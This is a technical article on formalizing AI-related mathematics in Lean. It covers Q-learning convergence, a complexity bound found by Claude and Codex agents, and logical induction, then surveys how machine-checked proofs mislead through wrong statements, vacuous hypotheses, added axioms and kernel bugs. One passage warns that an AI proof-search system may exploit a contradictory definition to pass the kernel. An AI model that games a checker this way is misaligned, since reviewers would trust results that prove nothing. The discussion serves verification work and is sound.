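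Each sample is noisy, so the estimates can get worse on any particular step. Zhang proves that a single number L, which measures the overall error, falls on average. For Q-learning, Zhang measures the error using a p-norm with a large p. This norm is smooth, as the argument requires, and close to the largest error in any state, which is the quantity that shrinks by the factor γ. The maximum itself isn't smooth, so the argument can't use it directly. For errors of 3 and 4, the maximum is 4, the Euclidean norm (p = 2) is 5, and the norm with p = 10 is about 4.02.

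The Robbins–Siegmund theorem then turns a fall on average into convergence. In a typical application, the expected value of L after step t, given everything so far, is at most

(1 − cα)·L + Cα²

for some positive constants c and C, with α the step size at step t. If the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, L tends to 0 with probability 1. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. They are large enough in total to correct any starting error and small enough for the noise to die out.

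Samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so Zhang considers the algorithm only at selected steps, far enough apart for the chain to have nearly forgotten where it was. To show that the chain does forget, the project includes a theorem of elementary number theory:

*If a set of positive integers is closed under addition and has greatest common divisor 1, it contains every sufficiently large integer.*

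For example, a set closed under addition that contains 3 and 5 must contain every integer from 8 up. The theorem applies to the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to its starting state, which are closed under addition because one return can follow another. If their greatest common divisor is 1, a return is possible after any large enough number of steps. If the chain can also get from every state to every other, then after enough steps it could be in any state, wherever it began. Two copies with different starting points therefore have some chance of meeting in each long stretch, and the difference between their distributions shrinks geometrically.

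Much of the project is general material about Markov chains, matrices and random sequences. Zhang arranged the files to mirror Mathlib's, so that the general results would be easy to move there.

The theorems prove convergence with probability 1 but do not limit how long it takes, so learning could be impractically slow. They also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of the player's choice, so an agent whose policy changes as it learns may find different contents each time. The theorems do not cover this case unless someone can describe the predictor as part of the state.

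### A question about predicting sequences

A learner may also only predict each symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. Solomonoff's predictor does this well for every computable sequence, but no program can compute the predictor itself. Vanessa Kosoy has been looking for predictors that run in a reasonable time and make few mistakes on sequences that are simple in a more limited sense than having a short program.

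Two of her complexity measures matter here. A zipline program builds a long word by interleaving shorter ones, taking one symbol from each in turn and stopping when the next word in turn has no symbols left. Interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c. The program can reuse any word it has built, and its size is the total number of inputs to all its interleaving steps. The zipline complexity of x, or ZLC(x), is the size of the smallest program whose output begins with x. The word 0101…01 with 1,024 symbols has a program of size 38, made up of 19 steps with two inputs each. Nine doublings make 512 zeros, nine more make 512 ones, and a last step interleaves them.

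An arithmetic repetition system describes a word by giving some symbols outright and copying the others from earlier positions, along evenly spaced sequences of positions. ARC(x) is the smallest total number of given symbols and copying rules that determine x. For 0101…01, three are enough: the first symbol is 0, the second is 1, and each later symbol equals the one two places before it.

Kosoy's polynomial-time predictor makes at most a constant times ARC(x)·log n mistakes on a word x of length n. No known polynomial-time predictor has a comparable guarantee for ZLC, but hers would if ARC were never much larger than ZLC. She proved that ARC(x) is at most a constant times n^(1/3)·ZLC(x) and asked whether the factor n^(1/3) could be made smaller.

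It was not. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, proved that

ARC(x) ≤ 2·n^(1/4)·ZLC(x)

for every word x of length n, and that no exponent below 1/4 would do. Kosoy's bound was correct, but it was not tight. For a word of 10¹² symbols, her factor is about 45,000 and Mayer's is 2,000.

The exponent arises because the order in which copies of a word's symbols appear can change along the word. If a program uses the same short word v in two places, symbol number t of v might appear in x at both position 4t and position 2t + 1. Copying must go from the earlier position to the later one. The earlier position is 4t when t = 0, but 2t + 1 from t = 1 onwards. Each such change in order can require new copying rules.

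Suppose the two positions are st + i and s*t + i*, where s is larger than s* and each offset is smaller than its step. The sequence with step s can be ahead only if (s − s*)t < i* − i, which implies t < s*. Then t² ≤ s*t ≤ st + i < n, so the sequence with the larger step can be ahead only while t < √n.

Mayer's proof of the upper bound handles the smallest values of t one at a time, up to a threshold proportional to μ, and the rest in blocks. Ignoring constants, the first part requires μ rules for each unit of the program's size, and the second requires √n/μ. The total is smallest when μ = n^(1/4). Handling all the values in blocks gives Kosoy's exponent of 1/3.

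To show that the exponent cannot be lower, Mayer constructs words in which the lead changes as often as possible and fills the stretches between changes with random bits. A copying rule that reproduces u new random bits is correct with probability about 2⁻ᵘ. At most n⁴ rules matter, so if u is five times log₂ n, the chance that any of them works is roughly 1/n. Each rule can therefore copy only a few new bits. If the lead passes among H copies, the description needs about H rules per unit of program size, apart from logarithmic factors. Such a word must be about H⁴ symbols long, so H is about n^(1/4).

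Kosoy's predictor for ARC therefore doesn't give the guarantee she wanted for ZLC. Some other efficient predictor might still achieve it. Kosoy had already proved that, for a restricted class of programs called synchronous, ARC is no larger than the size of the smallest program, so her predictor works well for that class. ARC can also be much smaller than ZLC. Mayer describes a word of a billion symbols whose ARC is below 61 and whose ZLC is over a million.

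Lean checks every numbered definition, statement and proof step that is original to Mayer's paper, using only the standard axioms. Most of the results the paper cites are not formalized, and formal proofs that use other cited comparisons take them as hypotheses. Kosoy's n^(1/3) bound has no separate Lean proof, but it follows from Mayer's stronger bound.

Claude and Codex AI agents found the constructions and proofs, and Claude agents drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Codex found the first polynomial gap between the measures, with exponent 1/6, and an upper bound of n^(1/4) with an extra logarithmic factor. Claude Opus found the first matching lower bound. Mayer chose the research directions and which proofs to use, and asked for better exponents and simpler proofs.

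An agent from the other company's model family reviewed each piece of work blind, and each piece had a 10% chance of a further independent audit. Codex also compared the Lean statements with the text and carried out four full audits of the paper. Three of those audits found errors, which the agents corrected. Mayer read the main text in full and the appendices at the level of their arguments, and compared the Lean definitions and statements of the three main results with the paper. Mayer's comparison matters most to a reader who trusts Lean, and it took far less reading than checking the proofs would have.

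### What other models would need

It is unclear whether anyone has formalized Solomonoff induction, AIXI, Pearl's causal graphs or the good regulator theorem from cybernetics. Their core arguments differ greatly in difficulty.

The main convergence theorem for Solomonoff's predictor M has a short proof if we assume that M is universal. Suppose a distribution μ generates a sequence of binary digits, and M gives every finite sequence at least w times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to M's is then at most ln(1/w). Its expected value is a sum of one term per digit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between μ's and M's predictions for that digit. The expected squared differences therefore add up to at most ½ ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. If w is 1/1000, the total is at most 3.46.

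A Lean proof of this much would need probability theory but not computability theory. Constructing an M that has such a w for every computable μ is harder. It requires a universal machine and a way to list all the predictors in the class, including some that stop producing output and whose probabilities therefore add up to less than 1. The false claim about convergence on every random sequence concerns this harder part. Formalizing AIXI would also require environments that respond to actions and a proof that a best policy exists over an infinite future.

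For causal graphs, the main theorem to formalize is that d-separation in a graph is equivalent to conditional independence in every distribution that fits the graph. The formalizer would have to define paths, blocked paths and conditional independence, and then, whenever d-separation fails, construct a distribution that fits the graph but lacks the corresponding conditional independence.

The good regulator theorem would probably be the easiest to check. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The aim is to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. The theorem is that at least one of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

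The proof for finitely many states and responses starts with a regulator that chooses at random between two responses to some state. As the probability of one response goes from 0 to 1, the distribution of outcomes changes along a straight line. Entropy is concave, so it is lowest at one end of that line. The regulator can therefore drop one of the two responses without increasing the entropy, and repeating this for every state removes all randomness from its choices.

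This is much weaker than the title suggests. If the outcome is whatever the regulator does, a regulator that ignores the system and always gives the same response achieves an entropy of 0. It satisfies the theorem, though it isn't a model of anything in the usual sense.

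## Has logical induction been checked, and what would it take?

Logical induction, a method modeled on a stock market, can assign a probability to a mathematical statement such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" before anyone has calculated the digit. Probability theory alone can't do this because it requires certainty about every theorem. If the statement is true, it is a theorem, so a reasoner who obeyed probability theory exactly would have to know the digit without calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead requires that beliefs become consistent over time and that no efficient bettor can exploit them along the way.

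A web search on 6 December 2026 found no Lean formalization of logical induction. It was a single query and did not separately cover preprints, forums or the Isabelle and Rocq archives, so a partial formalization may exist. The original paper has more than 125 pages, and most of the proofs are in its appendices.

### The criterion

The definition of a logical inductor has four ingredients:

- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ could contain everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves in at most n symbols.
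- A market is a computable sequence of price lists. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and it is a rational number between 0 and 1.
- A trader has a strategy for each day, which consists of finitely many sentences and a formula for how many shares of each to buy. A negative number means selling. The formulas can use prices up to and including that day's, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and the function 1/max(1, x), so they are all continuous.
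- A world makes every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible, as long as the deductive process has not yet ruled it out.

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. The trader exploits the market if its net worths, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. In Lean, the definitions would look roughly like this:

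```lean
def worths (T : Trader) (P : ℕ → Prices) (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Set ℝ :=
  {x | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible (D n), x = netWorth T P n W}

def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : ℕ → Prices) (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
  BddBelow (worths T P D) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (worths T P D)

def LogicalInductor (P : ℕ → Prices) (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
  Computable P ∧ ∀ T, PolyTime T → ¬ Exploits T P D
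```

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10, the trader's lowest net worth is −$4.50, reached on day 9 in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10, no such world is plausible. The trader's net worth reaches $50 by day 100 and keeps growing without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the trader's net worth would have no lower bound either, and the trader would not exploit the market.

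A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in the deductive process, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Setting one day's prices

Each day's prices depend on what traders want to buy, which depends on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity for a single trader with an algorithm called the market maker. It relies on a map like the one in Nash's proof, which raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. If the trader demands T(p) shares at price p, the map changes the price to

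max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

For example, suppose a trader deals in one sentence and demands 1 − 3p shares. The map sends p to 1 − 2p, or to 0 if 1 − 2p is negative. It leaves only p = 1/3 unchanged, and at that price the trader buys nothing. A trader who demands 2 − p shares wants to buy at every price, so the map always gives 1. At a price of $1 this trader still buys one share, but it cannot profit, because the share is never worth more than $1. With several sentences, if the map leaves the prices unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it makes no profit in any world.

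Applying the map repeatedly may never reach such prices. With a demand of 1 − 3p and a starting price of 0, the price alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that an unchanged price exists for one sentence, but the proof for several sentences needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which has been proved in Isabelle and, outside Mathlib, in Lean. A price between 0 and 1 corresponds to a mixed strategy over two options, so prices for k sentences have the same geometry as the mixed strategies in a game with k players and two options each. Lyu and Li's Lean proof of Nash's theorem already handles that case.

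The unchanged price may be irrational. For example, a trader that demands 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops buying at 1/√2 (about 0.7071). The market maker therefore looks for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world on day n. At a price of 0.7, this trader buys 0.02 shares and gains at most 0.02 × 0.3 = $0.006, which is within the limit up to day 7. The market maker tries finite lists of rational prices one by one. It can test each list because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, and the search succeeds because the trader's strategy is continuous. The trader's total gains never exceed $1.

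*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) restates the theory using typed functions, which is close to what a formalizer would write. A trader takes a day and a price in [0,1] for each sentence, and returns a rational number of shares for each sentence. The type does not require continuity, and simply adding that requirement would prevent traders from responding to prices. A continuous function from real prices to rational amounts has to be constant, because to change value it would have to pass through irrational numbers.

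Restricting prices to rational numbers causes the opposite problem. A trader could buy one share if its price p satisfies p² < 1/2 and sell one if p² > 1/2. No rational p satisfies p² = 1/2, so this strategy is continuous on the rational numbers. But at every rational price the trader gains more than 29 cents in some world, so from day 2 the market maker's search would never end. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid both problems because their formulas also make sense for real prices and give rational amounts whenever the prices are rational.

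### Combining all the traders

The market maker can defeat any single trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader at once. Adding their strategies together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. An algorithm called the budgeter therefore limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. If a trader with a $1 budget orders three shares at 50 cents, it could lose $1.50, so the budgeter reduces the order to two shares. It blocks further trades once the original strategy would have lost the whole budget in some plausible world. A trader whose net worth always stays above −b is unaffected.

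The trading firm then combines the budgeted traders. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial. If a program has not produced a valid strategy within the time its polynomial allows, it makes no trades that day.

The firm includes trader number k from day k onwards, once for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales each copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. There are infinitely many copies, but the firm can compute its strategy each day because only the first n traders are active on day n and sufficiently large budgets don't restrict their trades.

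Each day, the full algorithm runs the trading firm, which computes its strategy from past prices, and then the market maker, which sets prices that limit the firm's gain. The firm's net worth therefore stays below $1 in every world. If trader k never loses as much as b dollars, the firm receives a share 2^(−k−b) of the trader's profit and loses at most $2 on everything else. The trader's net worth, counting only trades from day k onwards, must then stay below 3·2^(k+b) dollars. For the third trader on the list with a budget of $2, the limit is $96. No efficient trader can exploit the market, because each one has some finite limit.

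The theorem covers every deductive process, including inconsistent ones, which a formal proof would need to treat separately. If Dₙ contains a sentence and its negation, no world is plausible, so the budgeter's formula takes the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of an empty set. Lean defines this as 0 for real numbers, so the budgeter would cancel every order, and the lemma that it doesn't change safe traders' orders would be false. The theorem still holds in this case because only the days before the contradiction count towards exploitation. Those days give finitely many net worths, so no trader can exploit any market.

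### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, then derived ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. The basic method is to show that some efficient trader could exploit any market that lacked a given property.

The price of each sentence converges, for example. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. But the trader must limit its holdings. If it bought 10 shares before the first sale, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, it would profit every round, but its net worth would have no lower bound. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share. It also increases its trades gradually as the price moves past each threshold, which keeps the strategy continuous.

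The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory, and any sentence the theory cannot refute has a limiting price above 0. If the price of such a sentence fell to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, getting unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. Some world where the sentence is true is plausible on every day, so the trader's plausible net worths would have no upper bound. The argument works even if the sentence is false, because the criterion counts every plausible world.

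Logical inductors can also assign high probability to theorems long before the deductive process proves them. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1, however long their proofs are. For example, φₙ could be "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols", where f is any computable function. A program can write this sentence down without calculating f(n), and PA proves every sentence in the sequence if PA is consistent. Unlike DupocBot, a logical inductor can rely on such a sentence without finding a proof of it. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

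The prices match the frequencies in patterns that no efficient method can predict. If no efficient method can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents before the deductive process proves or disproves it.

Sentences about the market itself could cause a paradox. Suppose χₙ is the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price converges to 80 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will be on. The proof requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. If a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell one otherwise, the market maker's map would send every price below 80 cents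 to $1 and every other price to $0, so no price would map to itself.

These theorems do not bound how long convergence takes, and no computable function can bound it for every theorem of PA. Suppose a computable function gave a deadline after which the price of any given theorem stays above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. For any sentence, we could search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so its price must eventually miss a deadline. The search would therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which is impossible.

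### Where polynomial time matters

The proof that a logical inductor exists uses polynomial time only to list the traders. The market maker works against any trader, and the trading firm does not have to be efficient itself. A formalizer could therefore start with a theorem that doesn't mention running time:

```lean
theorem exists_unexploited (traders : ℕ → Trader)
    (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (hD : Monotone D) :
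    ∃ P : ℕ → Prices, ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (traders k) P D
```

The hypothesis `hD` is that the deductive process never withdraws a sentence. The definition of a market requires `P` to be computable, which the theorem does not guarantee. For that, the list of traders and the deductive process must be computable, and the formalizer must show that a program can carry out every step of the construction. None of this requires the traders to run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same method would work with linear-time traders, although the resulting market would have fewer of the desirable properties.

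Proofs of the properties depend on what efficient traders can do. In the convergence proof, the trader only has to write down formulas that refer to its own earlier trades. In the proof that a market recognises theorems early, the trader must also determine which of its shares have already paid off, which can be slow. On day n it runs the check for n steps and treats the share as unresolved if the check has not finished.

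Many of the later theorems depend on a lemma about return on investment, whose proof needs a more complicated trader. This trader runs a family of strategies and recalculates the market's past prices to see which investments are certain to be profitable. It can do this because the market is computable. The theorems about self-knowledge and self-trust mostly follow from earlier theorems, so their proofs need few new traders.

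A formalizer could therefore prove the properties for any class whose traders can refer to their own past trades, run any program for a limited number of steps, and combine a suitable family of strategies into one. Someone would then have to show that at least one such class exists, because otherwise the theorems might not apply to anything.

Primitive recursive functions look like the easiest choice. These are the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Mathlib already has a theory of them, including a proof that running any program for a limited number of steps is primitive recursive. A program can list them, and they include every polynomial-time function, so a computable market that no primitive recursive trader can exploit is a logical inductor in the original sense. The printed proofs should carry over to such a market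 with few changes. However, the resulting theorems would cover only markets that meet this stronger criterion, not every logical inductor as the originals do.

### The lemmas to be checked

The table divides the work into steps. "Available" means a proof assistant already has the main result, while "routine" and "hard" are estimates based on the printed proofs.

| Step | What it involves | Status |
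|---|---|---|
| Plausible worlds | Truth tables for finitely many sentences | Routine |
| Trading strategies | Proving that every formula is continuous | Routine |
| Unchanged prices | Brouwer's theorem | Available |
| Rational prices | A search that must succeed | Routine |
| Budgeter | Limiting losses, with a separate case for contradictions | Routine |
| Trading firm | Replacing an infinite sum with a finite one | Routine |
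| Computable market | Showing that a program can carry out the construction | Hard |
| Convergence and positive limits | Building a trader for each | Routine for a suitable class |
| Limiting distribution | Extending prices to a probability measure | Routine |
| Early recognition of theorems | Traders that run slow checks for a limited time | Hard |
| Return on investment | Combining many strategies and recalculating prices | Hard |
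| Polynomial time | Counting the steps of every trader's program | Hard |
| Self-referential sentences | Coding formulas as numbers and the diagonal lemma | Available |
| Self-knowledge and self-trust | Describing the market's own prices in arithmetic | Hard |

The limiting distribution is easier to formalize because Mathlib has a general theorem for extending probabilities from simple events to a full probability measure. The theorem's main condition follows from the compactness of propositional logic.

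A formalizer could use the Foundation library for self-reference. Reservoir lists Mathlib as a dependency of Foundation, so one project can use both. The missing part is the connection between the market's program and an arithmetical formula for its prices. This connection is needed because a paradoxical sentence about another market would prove nothing about this one.

The hard steps are hard because each trader's program needs its own proof that it is efficient, which the paper usually gives in a sentence. None of these steps appears to need a new mathematical idea. Proving the existence theorem without computability would be a much smaller project, and it would already test the market maker, the budgeter and the trading firm.

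### A result without a published proof

Some later work on logical induction is even harder to check, because it has circulated only in forum discussions. One result discussed there is that a trader can exploit a market that uses a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day, even though these prices seem ideal. One participant then reported an unpublished proof about "weak logical induction", a more permissive criterion that allows constant prices.

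According to that report, any method of setting prices that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion. The weaker criterion accepts additional methods only if they are tailored to particular deductive processes. The participant credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the work of finding the proof. The participant was recalling the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions, so readers have neither an exact statement nor a proof to check. A Lean statement with `sorry` in place of the proof would at least specify the weaker criterion and list the assumptions.

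## What can a machine-checked proof still get wrong?

Suppose someone writes the weaker criterion for logical induction in Lean, and an AI system proves the reported theorem about it. Lean's kernel would confirm that the proof establishes the statement in the file. A reader would still have to check whether that statement is the theorem people had discussed, and whether the file assumes the hard part of the proof. Some proof engineers compare checked proofs to statistics because both can be accurate and still mislead.

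### A statement that says something else

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of it and proved that version in Lean. A theorem with the same flaw looks like this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
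    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis's version passed six kernel checks and added no axioms. Trying n = 20 exposes the fault, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 6 was the only one equal to 3 + 3. The proof above also never uses the assumption that n is even, which is another warning sign because 11 is not the sum of two primes.

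A similar error can occur in decision theory because Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0. Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, which means dividing by the probability of the act. Suppose an agent is certain to take $1 when it could have taken $10. The probability of taking $10 is 0, so its expected utility in Lean is 0, and the agent counts as an expected-utility maximiser for taking $1. Evaluating the definition for an act with probability 0 reveals the problem, and requiring every act to have a positive probability fixes it.

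Mismatches also arise without intent to mislead. According to Xena, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper.

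The website Artificial Wasteland used 26 Lean files to support pages that called their results machine-checked. *The Footprint Moved*, from the same site, reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

A formal statement can also match its source exactly and still miss the question people care about. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a million-dollar prize problem asks whether they can break down by predicting infinite speed. OpenAI proved that they can if a specially designed external force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but most experts wanted an answer without one. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre accepts that OpenAI settled the prize problem but says that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes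 equations is not" settled. Comparing the Lean code with the official text would not have revealed this mismatch. Dominance in Newcomb's problem is a similar case, because the dispute is about which theorem to apply.

### Conditions that nothing can meet

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose a file defines a safe agent as one that carries out every order and never does harm:

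```lean
inductive Action | wait | help | harm

structure SafeAgent where
  act : Action → Action        -- from the action ordered to the action taken
  obedient : ∀ a, act a = a
  harmless : ∀ a, act a ≠ .harm

theorem anything (A : SafeAgent) (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (A.obedient .harm) (A.harmless .harm)
```

If someone orders the agent to do harm, `obedient` requires it to comply and `harmless` requires it not to. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so `anything` proves every statement `P`, including both that safe agents never deceive their users and that they always do. The proof contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms anything` reports no axioms.

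This contradiction is easy to see, but one in a definition with twenty conditions might take pages to derive. An AI system searching for any proof the kernel will accept may find it before the author does.

Asking for one example of a safe agent reveals the fault:

```lean
example : SafeAgent where
  act := fun a => a
  obedient := fun _ => rfl
  harmless := fun a => sorry   -- impossible when a is harm
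```

The first condition requires the agent to do whatever it is told. The last line then requires a proof that no order is an order to do harm, which is false. One repair is to weaken the first condition to `∀ a, a ≠ .harm → act a = a`. An agent that waits when ordered to do harm and otherwise obeys meets both conditions. The proof of `anything` no longer compiles, because using `obedient` on an order to do harm now requires a proof that `harm` is not `harm`.

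The example should resemble the agents the theorem is meant to describe. Li's printed axioms fail this test because only an agent indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them. An example that fails the conditions also helps, but none exists for AIXI's Pareto optimality.

*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contains both kinds of example. It concerns the Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if they all hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. The paper adds a mechanism that lets players attest in advance that they will cooperate. It proves that attesting is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than not attesting and sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium for which no other outcome is better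 for everyone.

For example, suppose a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, and a mechanism sends both players after the stag if both attest and after hares otherwise. If the other player attests, a player earns 4 by attesting instead of 3. If the other player does not attest, the player earns 3 either way.

All of this depends on honest attestations. If a player could attest and then hunt hares anyway, the partner would get 0. Lean cannot prove that people or programs outside the file are honest, so the paper makes their honesty its only trust assumption, called `TrustedOracle`. It then gives one oracle that satisfies the assumption, to show that it can be met, and one that doesn't, to show that it rules some oracles out.

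### A hard step assumed

A conditional theorem, such as the checked version of Wakker's theorem, can be useful as long as readers know which step it assumes, but they cannot always learn this from the abstract.

In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) study a decision-maker who can consult two sources of information before acting. The value of a source is how much consulting it raises the expected reward. They prove that if no report from the first source would change the best act, consulting it never lowers the value of the second. In their example, the first source has no value by itself, but consulting it raises the value of the second by a quarter, from 3/44 to 15/176.

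Their proof compares two functions of the decision-maker's beliefs. Let h be the expected reward from acting at once, and g the expected reward from consulting the second source before acting. For either function, the Jensen gap is the amount by which its average value after a report from the first source exceeds its value before. The second source is worth g − h, so the first source changes that value by

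(gap of g) − (gap of h).

If the same act remains best whatever the first source reports, h is linear over all the beliefs involved, so its gap is 0. Because g is convex, its gap is never negative, so the difference is at least 0.

The Lean version of the theorem assumes that the gap of h is 0 and the gap of g is at least 0, without mentioning acts that remain best. All that is left to prove is that a non-negative number minus zero is non-negative. Shah and colleagues correctly point out that this version is more general than the printed one, since the gap of h could be 0 for other reasons. They also explain the replacement and list the Lean name of each result, as more papers should. But their claim that the code proves "all results" is too strong, because readers have to supply the step from unchanged acts to a gap of 0 themselves. That step takes two lines here, but in another paper it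 could be the hard part of the proof.

Applying a theorem to a concrete case exposes assumptions like these. To apply the Lean theorem to Shah and colleagues' own example, someone would have to prove from the table of rewards that the gap of h is 0.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) connects a training objective for AI systems with a theory of how agents act under uncertainty. The paper reports a Lean check of only the "algebraic core" of each result and gives the details in an appendix. But its argument also relies on analysis, such as the theorem that a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance. A Lean file that took this theorem as a hypothesis would check only the algebra built on it.

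### Added axioms

An author can also assume a claim by declaring it as a Lean axiom. Unlike a hypothesis, an axiom does not appear in the statement of any theorem that uses it, so a reader has to check the axiom list as well as the statement.

A plausible axiom can contradict the rest of a file. An author who wants an agent to trust its own proofs might add an axiom that the agent's theory proves □A → A for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove every sentence. If the file also contained a proof that the theory is consistent, one could derive a contradiction in Lean, and from that any theorem.

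The Stag Hunt paper makes the axiom check automatic for all 56 of its declarations. For the dominance theorem, such a check would look like this:

```lean
/-- info: 'dominance' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms dominance
```

If a later edit changes the list, the message no longer matches and the build fails. This protects a project against a careless contributor, human or AI.

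*From Agents to Axioms* describes a similar system for a Lean library of statistical learning theory. AI agents proposed changes, which the project merged only if the code compiled and passed an axiom audit and other automatic checks. In about 62 hours, the agents opened 67 sets of changes, and the project merged 60. Compiling the code and auditing its axioms cannot show whether a theorem has the right statement, so somebody still has to read the statements.

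A theorem's axiom list can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0. The file had not changed, but the proof used a library fact that Lean had replaced with one whose own proof needs the axiom of choice. An axiom list is therefore meaningful only together with the version of Lean that produced it.

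### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the proof because of a bug in its kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

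The bug affected inductive types that contain other types. To check such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, and some parameters disappeared from it before the kernel had checked them. Someone could prove a contradiction by putting a meaningless expression in one of those parameters. Ordinary Lean code could not do this, because the part of Lean that reads users' code would have rejected the expression first. The Collatz proof used metaprogramming (code that writes code) to send the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

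The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Rust kernel that should have caught it. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel missed, but a different bug let it through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it had copied that part of the design. A second kernel therefore adds less protection if it is out of date or copies part of the first one's design.

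Lean can also report a false proof as accepted even when its kernel is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled text that made Lean show a nonsensical proof as correct. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Re-checking a proof has become much easier. In June 2026 the Lean FRO launched Comparator, which exports a proof and checks it again inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can do little damage. Lean has included a similar command, `lake check`, since version 4.35.0. Its `--paranoid` option runs four additional kernels.

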